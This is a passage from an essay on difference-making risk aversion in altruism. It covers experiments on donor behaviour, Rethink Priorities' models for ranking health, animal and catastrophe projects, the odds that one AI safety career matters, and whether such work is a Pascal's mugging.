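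Jon Elster objected in 2011 that giving for the sake of warm glow is incoherent. The glow comes from seeing oneself as having acted for someone else's sake. A donor who knows she gave to feel good can't see herself that way, so the feeling should fade when she pursues it directly. The objection still allows for warm glow as a by-product of giving for other reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, suggested a compromise in 2009. He called good feelings "fuzzies" and units of good "utilons", and advised people to buy them separately, because the gift that provides the most of one per dollar rarely provides the most of the other. Evie could spend $50 on bednets for the satisfaction of having helped, and choose where to give the other $950 purely by expected value. By her own estimates, the total expected value would be only about 5% lower than if she gave everything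 to extinction prevention.

Whether $50 is enough depends on what she wants. If she just wants to have helped someone, a small gift may satisfy her. But if she values the difference she makes at its square root, as in the coin example, a reliable gift of $50 is worth only about 22% as much to her as a reliable gift of $1,000, and she will want to move more of the money. Elster's objection is also relevant, because she is deliberately buying a feeling. She may be able to avoid it by setting the $50 aside for her own sake and then choosing bednets because children need them.

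### What donors do when results are uncertain

Experiments suggest that many people prefer charities with reliable results, but they don't show why. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, recruited a representative sample of 1,506 people in the UK and analysed the 1,245 who passed enough of their comprehension and attention checks. Participants earned small sums, which they could keep or donate. They first saw two charities, one that provided bednets, deworming drugs or cash transfers and one that worked on pandemics, nuclear war or risks from AI. About 36% of participants gave something, and 84.7% of these donors chose the more reliable charity. Later, each participant saw a single charity picked at random. Of those who saw a reliable one, 36.3% gave, compared with 22.8% of those who saw an uncertain one.

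The researchers also measured attitudes to risk and ambiguity. In the risk task, participants could open any number of 25 boxes for 2p each, but lost all their winnings from the task if they opened the one containing a bomb. In the ambiguity task, they bet on Ellsberg's urns. Neither attitude predicted which type of charity people chose, and follow-up tests indicated that any effect was negligible. People who described their past giving as purely altruistic were relatively more willing to support an uncertain charity when they saw only one, which fits the idea that the desire for certainty isn't altruistic. But this group was small, and the effect didn't appear when people chose between two charities.

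These results count against a general dislike of risk as the explanation, but the tasks measured caution about the participants' own money, which is neither outcome risk aversion nor difference-making risk aversion. Outcome risk aversion would often favour preventing pandemics and nuclear war, so it doesn't explain the preference for bednets very well. Beliefs about impact might explain it better. People who chose an uncertain charity also tended to rate its impact higher, so many of the others may have thought that bednets do more good. The participants probably weren't thinking of odds like Evie's either, since 101 other people who rated the uncertain charities' chances of success from 0 to 10 gave an average between 4 and 5.

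Some donors use risk as an excuse not to give. Exley (2016, *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*) ran an experiment with 100 Stanford undergraduates. She first found how large a donation to the American Red Cross each student valued as much as receiving $10. She then measured how much the students valued lotteries that would pay the Red Cross either that amount or nothing. A 5% risk of nothing lowered a lottery's value by 8% when the alternative was a certain donation to the Red Cross, but by 32% when the alternative was money for themselves. Villeval and her co-authors found that people use ambiguity as an excuse to about the same extent.

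When the students had nothing to gain themselves, they valued a 50% chance of a donation about half as much as a certain one. This is close to risk neutrality. If they were strongly averse to making no difference, they should have valued the chance at well below half. But the sums were small, and a student who sends a few dollars to the Red Cross may not care much whether she made a difference.

People may also split their donations for reasons other than wanting to be sure of having helped. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, asked 1,403 Americans how they would divide hypothetical donations. In one question, 349 of them divided money between a single project with a 75% chance of helping many children and several projects that each had a 70% chance of helping some. On average they gave 31% to the several projects, much as Mustafa might. But people also split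 their donations when the question didn't mention risk. When one charity could save a life for $10,000 and another needed $12,500, they gave about 19% to the more expensive one. Another group was also asked about the single project and the several projects, and gave similar answers whether the question asked for the right division or the most efficient one. Some people may therefore have split the money because they thought it would do more good.

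None of these experiments varied what would happen without the participant's gift, so we can't use them to distinguish the two kinds of risk aversion. A better test would offer a choice like the one in the coin example, between a gift that is certain to help and one that helps only if things would otherwise go badly. With the right amounts, people who are risk-averse about how the world turns out would choose the gift that might not help, and people who are risk-averse about their own contribution would choose the one that is certain to.

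### Could making a difference matter in itself?

One defence of the attitude treats it as a practical rule for people with limited knowledge. A donor can estimate what her gift to a malaria charity will do, but she has no idea how much good the whole universe will contain afterwards. She might therefore try to add value where she can and avoid making things worse, even if she ultimately wants the best possible world. Utilitarians sometimes similarly defend special care for family and friends on the grounds that people usually know best what those close to them need.

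But not knowing the total is only a reason to think in terms of differences, and doesn't justify being cautious about them. A donor who maximises expected value can ignore the total too, but for a cautious person it matters. Someone who must repay $1,000 tomorrow and has $950 should look for a safe way to get another $50. If she has only $100, a long shot makes more sense. A rule that ignores how much she already has can't distinguish these cases, and a donor who ignores the state of the world has the same problem.

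Another defence is that what we actually bring about matters morally. Thomas Nagel famously discussed a puzzle about this in his work on moral luck. If two people drive home drunk, equally recklessly, and one arrives safely while the other kills a child who runs into the road, most of us blame the second driver more. We may similarly give more credit to a rescuer who succeeds than to one whose equally good attempt fails. If an agent chooses B in the coin example and the coin lands heads, the world goes well but she has contributed nothing, so she might prefer A in order to be an actual cause of good.

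Jacinta's rescue shows the danger of valuing this too highly, because she becomes the cause of the child's survival by pushing ahead of a better rescuer. We could withhold credit from anyone who makes a good outcome less likely, but this doesn't show that the credit for choosing A is worth what we give up by choosing it. Moral luck also concerns how we judge people after the event, and both drivers had the same reason not to drive. The people who need help have no reason to prefer that a donor play safe just because the donor would expect to earn more credit.

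Perhaps improvement is valuable in itself. Many people think a life that begins in depression and ends among friends is better than one that goes the other way, even if both contain the same total happiness. If the same is true of the world, a donor might reasonably prefer actions that are likely to make things better. But improvement over time isn't the same as the difference an act makes. A vaccination programme that stops a disease from returning makes a large difference even though nothing gets better than it was before. And if improvement does make the world's history more valuable, a benevolent person already cares about it, whoever brings it about, so caution about that value would be outcome risk aversion.

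People also seem to apply the attitude to other people's giving, which a desire for meaning in one's own life can't easily explain. Suppose Jane, a major philanthropist, moves millions of dollars from programmes against child malnutrition to improving conditions at insect farms. She thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient, but there are so many of them that she expects to do more good this way. A bystander who doesn't care whether Jane's life is meaningful might still protest that she is almost certainly wasting the money.

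The protest could instead arise because Jane is taking help away from children, because her 1% is little more than a guess, or because many people care more about humans than insects whatever the odds. Even a bystander who is worried about waste may be thinking about what philanthropists achieve together. In that case she should worry less about long shots on unrelated questions, since 300 independent attempts with a 1% chance each have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

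### Staying motivated

An altruist who doesn't mind risk may still need some successes to keep going. Suppose she could give 90% of her income but would stop after three years, or give 10% and continue for 40. The second plan does more good, because it gives away four years' income rather than 2.7. Repeated failure could also make her stop. If she would quit after five years without a success, putting a tenth of her effort into projects with quick results would be worthwhile as long as it kept her going for about seven months longer, even if those projects did no good themselves.

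This is a reason to seek successes she can see, which are not always the most probable ones. A bednet that saves a child without her knowing may do little for her morale, while a useful intermediate result from a project that will probably fail may do a lot. The argument also justifies only as much safe work as she needs to keep going. She should be a little suspicious of it, since Exley's students used risk as an excuse to keep their money, and she could use the fear of burning out in the same way. One check is whether earlier failures have actually discouraged her.

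## What the attitude implies for choosing causes and for careers in AI safety

Caution about the difference one makes often favours different causes from caution about how the world turns out. Clatterbuck compares two projects of similar cost in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*. One would improve the lives of 1,000 people by 40 units of value each. The other would relieve 100 million farmed shrimp of mild suffering, worth 0.01 units each, if shrimp can suffer, which the example assumes is 10% likely. Helping the people adds 40,000 units for certain, while helping the shrimp has a 10% chance of adding a million, for an expected value of 100,000.

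A donor who applies Buchak's rule to the state of the world, squaring probabilities, favours the shrimp even more strongly. Mass suffering among shrimp is the worst possibility and the project removes it, so helping them is worth 190,000 more than doing nothing by Clatterbuck's figures, compared with 40,000 for helping the people. But if she squares the probability that her own gift achieves something, the 10% becomes 1%, the shrimp project is worth only 10,000, and she helps the people.

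The shrimp project resembles option B in the coin example, since it does all its good in the case where the world would otherwise be worse. It doesn't dominate the alternative, because if shrimp feel nothing, helping people instead leaves the world better off. But real choices between charities can evidently have the feature that the coin example depends on.

### Scores for health, animal and catastrophe projects

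Clatterbuck wrote this for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. In 2023 the organisation published a larger comparison by her colleague Laura Duffy, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which uses three models of difference-making risk aversion.

The first model applies Buchak's rule to the difference a gift makes, so an outcome's weight depends on its rank from worst to best. At the moderate setting, a donor needs at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people before she prefers it to saving 10 for certain, whereas someone who maximises expected value needs only 1%. In the second model, weight depends on the stakes, so a very large harm gets more weight than its size alone would give it. In both models, work on catastrophes makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or causes one.

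In the third, lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as making a difference. Nobody knows how much a given project lowers it, so Duffy takes a range of estimates and gives extra weight to the worst of them. This is ambiguity aversion about one's own contribution. A donor who knew that her gift cut the risk by exactly one in a million would be certain of making that difference, however unlikely her gift was to prevent the catastrophe.

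Each score below is the order of magnitude of a project's effect per $1,000. Malaria nets score 1 because they prevent the loss of about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units, and −5 means worse than −100,000. The "risky" catastrophe project has higher expected value than the "conservative" one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Long-term projects have effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years, and near-term ones 100 to 1,000 years.

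| Project | Expected value | Rank-weighted, moderate | Lowered risk counts, less ambiguity aversion | Lowered risk counts, more ambiguity aversion | Outcome risk aversion, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risky catastrophe project | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 |
| Long-term conservative catastrophe project | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Near-term risky catastrophe project | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
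| Near-term conservative catastrophe project | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Better water for farmed shrimp | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The units differ between columns, so values are best compared within a column. The long-term risky project ranks first on expected value and last under moderate difference-making risk aversion. The stakes-weighted model also gives it −5. Malaria nets stay at 1 throughout. Hen campaigns go from 3 to 2, but the table drops the decimals, and the more precise figures are 3.1 and 2.8. The campaigns do well because hens are very likely to be sentient and each dollar affects many of them.

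The long-term conservative project's score depends on what the donor counts as a difference. It scores −3 if she counts only catastrophes actually averted, and 4 if she also counts lowered risk. She has to choose between these by deciding what she wants from her giving, because no experiment could settle the question.

Outcome risk aversion still ranks the long-term risky project first. But the bad states of the world in this model are suffering hens, suffering shrimp and the loss of the future's value. The model doesn't include a long and miserable future like the one Pettigrew considers, so survival always looks like the safe result.

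The attitude also affects choices within a cause. Campaigns for road safety laws, which have about a 24% chance of success, do roughly as much good on average as malaria nets. A low to moderate aversion to achieving nothing cuts the campaigns' value relative to nets by at least half.

### Why some scores fall below zero

Fear of futility can't produce a negative score by itself. If a project can only help or do nothing, its worst outcome is zero, and under Buchak's rule any chance of something better adds to that. The scores of −5 arise because the risky projects might make a catastrophe more likely. Duffy's definition of difference-making risk aversion covers both doing no good and doing harm, and the possible harm makes these projects worse than keeping the money. A donor like Evie, who worries only that her gift will be wasted, has a reason to prefer bednets but not to think extinction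 work is worse than nothing.

The size of the possible harm is mostly guesswork, as are many of the other inputs. The near-term and long-term scores differ by about two orders of magnitude because they assume different durations for a project's effects, and Duffy calls that duration incredibly difficult to assess. She puts the probability that shrimp are sentient at between 20% and 70%. The model also covers only a single small donation at one time, and it leaves out diversification, diminishing returns and knock-on effects. The lack of repeated donations is a serious gap for this attitude in particular, because its recommendations change with the period over which a donor adds up her impact.

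### How one fund uses these attitudes

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and passes them to other funds working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It combines 14 worldviews, which differ on questions such as how much animals matter, how much weight the far future deserves and how to treat risk. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that a fund is penalised under risk-averse worldviews if it might have no impact or do harm.

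One of the risk profiles described in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* multiplies harms by five. Another gives full weight to a fund's simulated results up to the 97.5th percentile, then quickly reduces the weight of better results, reaching zero at the 99.9th. Rethink Priorities accepts that this threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would change the results.

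This attitude can redirect a donor's entire budget. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* allocates $10 million for a donor who values only humans, including those in the far future. If she is neutral about risk, an AI safety fund scores about 10³⁰, and GiveWell, which supports well-studied health programmes, scores 20,024. If the best results are discounted, the AI fund's score falls to about −3 × 10³¹, while GiveWell's falls only to 19,796. The whole $10 million then shifts to GiveWell from a biosecurity fund, which had the highest risk-neutral score.

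Rethink Priorities describes this profile as distrust of the most optimistic scenarios. Such distrust is sensible when a model is full of guesses, but it should apply to extremely bad results too. The profile discounts only the good ones and counts possible harms in full, which is why the AI fund ends up so far below zero. The profile therefore reflects a preference about risk as well as doubt about the estimates.

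The profiles also apply to each fund's own effects, so they reflect caution about the difference a fund makes, not about how the world turns out. The Cross-Cause Fund isn't committed to any one profile, and its allocation depends heavily on how it combines them. Suppose the donor is 80% confident in discounting the best results and 20% confident in neutrality. If each view controls its share of the money, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If she averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets everything, because its score under neutrality is so large that it wins even with a 20% weight. Rethink Priorities uses a weighted mixture of six such methods.

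### One career among ten thousand

Someone considering a career in AI safety may hear that the risk of an AI catastrophe is high and also that her own chance of mattering is tiny. Both can be true, because the probability of a catastrophe, the probability that the field prevents one and the probability that one person's work is decisive are different numbers. Someone who wants to be sure that she mattered is concerned only with the last.

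Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that 10,000 people working on safety reduce it to 9%. Together they have a 1% chance of making the difference, or an average of one in a million each. The chance would vary a lot from person to person, and the next person to join might add less than the average.

One in a million is at least a plausible order of magnitude. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, says that researchers in surveys typically estimate that an effective project reduces existential risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per billion dollars. If a career costs $4 million in total, its chance of making the difference is between one in 25 million and one in 250,000. By the same figures, a $1,000 donation has a chance of between one in 100 billion and one in a billion. These chances are small, but they are at least ten trillion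 times larger than those in Evie's example.

Duffy's moderate setting treats a 5% chance as if it were 1%. If the risk function raises each probability to a fixed power, that power is about 1.54. The table applies this setting to the 10,000 workers, counts only the 8 billion people alive today, and assumes that each worker could instead save 200 lives for certain by taking another job and donating to health charities.

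| | One person | All 10,000 together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing the catastrophe | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Expected lives saved | 8,000 | 80 million |
| Risk-weighted lives saved | about 5 | about 6.7 million |
| Lives saved for certain by donating | 200 | 2 million |

People who each consider only their own difference prefer to donate, but the same people prefer to work on AI safety if they consider the difference they make together. The rule shrinks one person's chance of making a difference by a factor of about 1,700 but the field's chance by a factor of only about 12, so it gives their joint effect about 140 times as much weight as the sum of their individual effects. The individual and group preferences differ whenever a career of donating would save between about 5 and 670 lives.

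This is the problem of choosing a group again, and here it affects who takes which job. But thinking as a group doesn't remove all the discomfort, because the 10,000 still have a 99% chance of preventing nothing, whereas 10,000 bednet donors can be nearly certain that together they have saved many lives.

Possible harm is a bigger obstacle than futility. A safety researcher might cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one, perhaps by making a discovery that speeds up the development of dangerous systems. The rule gives that outcome about one and a half times its normal weight because it is the worst, and cuts the weight of success more than a thousandfold. Her career therefore scores below zero unless she is about 2,600 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, which hardly anyone could claim with confidence. For the whole field, the required ratio is about 18.

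If she counts lowering the risk as making a difference, she no longer has to discount her work because it will probably be futile. Provided the estimate is right, she is certain to reduce the risk by one in a million, which is worth 8,000 lives on average. That may be a healthier way to think about the job, but it largely gives up her original desire to affect what actually happens. She will have made this kind of difference even if nothing ever turns out differently because of her.

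### What career advisers say about risk

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on using their careers to do good, mostly rejects the wish to be sure of mattering. In *Expected value*, it argues that a 50% chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving 10 for certain. It also sees good arguments for individuals to take more career risk than normal, provided that they have a personal safety net and are careful about downsides. The condition about downsides reflects the same worry about backfiring that produces Duffy's negative scores, but without the extreme weighting.

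80,000 Hours doesn't advise people simply to maximise expected value, though. It would refuse a gamble with a 51% chance of making the future twice as valuable and a 49% chance of destroying the world. It also thinks people should be nearly neutral about risks to resources such as money only when they are small actors in their cause and their results don't depend on the same things as everyone else's. AI safety workers may not meet the second condition, since many of their projects could fail together if a popular research method doesn't work. These reasons for caution concern the world or a cause's total resources, so they don't give a person a reason to care whether she was the one who helped.

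An interviewee in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* says a job with a 1 in 20 chance of a huge impact "doesn't seem very appealing, including to me", because the other 19 times the effort is wasted. The interviewee infers that people neglect such work. If so, the attitude makes this work more valuable for anyone willing to do it, because the best opportunities are still open.

With Duffy's moderate setting, however, a cautious person gives a 1 in 20 chance a fifth of its normal weight and a one-in-a-million chance less than a thousandth. She might reasonably start a risky charity or research programme but still balk at a career whose value lies entirely in a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

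A risk-averse altruist can also look for safer work within AI safety. Clatterbuck suggests, as speculation, that AI governance and evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) look fairly safe to someone who is averse to risk. A pause in AI development looks riskier, since it might let malicious developers get ahead, and building more capable AI agents looks riskier still. In biosecurity, her examples of safer work are air filtration and protective equipment, which are unlikely to backfire and do some good even if no extinction-level pandemic ever comes. Someone in AI safety could similarly favour work that makes today's systems more reliable. They would be more certain of helping somebody, though perhaps less likely to prevent the worst outcomes.

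### Is AI safety a Pascal's mugging?

In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to create an enormous amount of happiness in return. You don't believe him, so he promises ten times as much, then ten times as much again. Unless your doubts grow as fast as his promises, handing over the wallet eventually has the higher expected value. Some people suspect that the case for spending a career on extinction risk works the same way.

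Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020) put this worry to Greaves in *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, two years before the working paper on making a difference. She thought that even giving the mugger your wallet was not obviously crazy, since the intuition against it might be wrong. She also sensed a difference between the mugging and work to prevent extinction, but wasn't sure how much of it came from the feeling that the mugger is trying to trick you, while preventing extinction is only "a battle with nature".

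Greaves had not seen an alternative to expected utility that worked. The obvious one is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but one can always divide an event into parts that each fall below it. For example, a 10% risk of catastrophe this century is a risk of about one in 500 million per minute. Someone who ignored everything less likely than one in 100 million could ignore the risk in every minute, and therefore the entire 10%.

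The best reply to the charge is that the field's chance of success needn't be tiny. In the invented example it is 1%, and each person's share is small only because 10,000 people divide the work. A voter's chance of deciding a national election is small for the same reason. The mugger's offer is different, because he is no more likely to be telling the truth if 10,000 people hand over their wallets. The case for AI safety work also doesn't always depend on astronomical numbers of future people. Clatterbuck reports an analysis by Duffy that covers only the next 120 to 180 years. In it, malaria nets are roughly as cost-effective as projects that cut existential risk by less than 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars, and projects that cut it by much more are 10 to 50 times as cost-effective as nets.

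On the other side, Clatterbuck asks how anyone could know that their chance is one in a million and not one in 100,000 or one in a billion. Working on these models left her more averse to ambiguity, though less drawn to difference-making risk aversion than before. Her doubt is serious because, at one in a billion, the career in the example saves only 8 of today's people on average, far fewer than the 200 that donating could save. The case for the career then rests on the value of future generations.

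However, being unsure which figure is right doesn't settle the matter in favour of donating. If one in a million and one in a billion are equally likely, her average chance is about one in two million, which still amounts to 4,000 lives. Only someone who gives most of the weight to the pessimistic figure would turn the job down on these numbers. A critic who calls AI safety a mugging therefore needs to show that the whole field is unlikely to achieve much, because one person's tiny share is almost no evidence of that.
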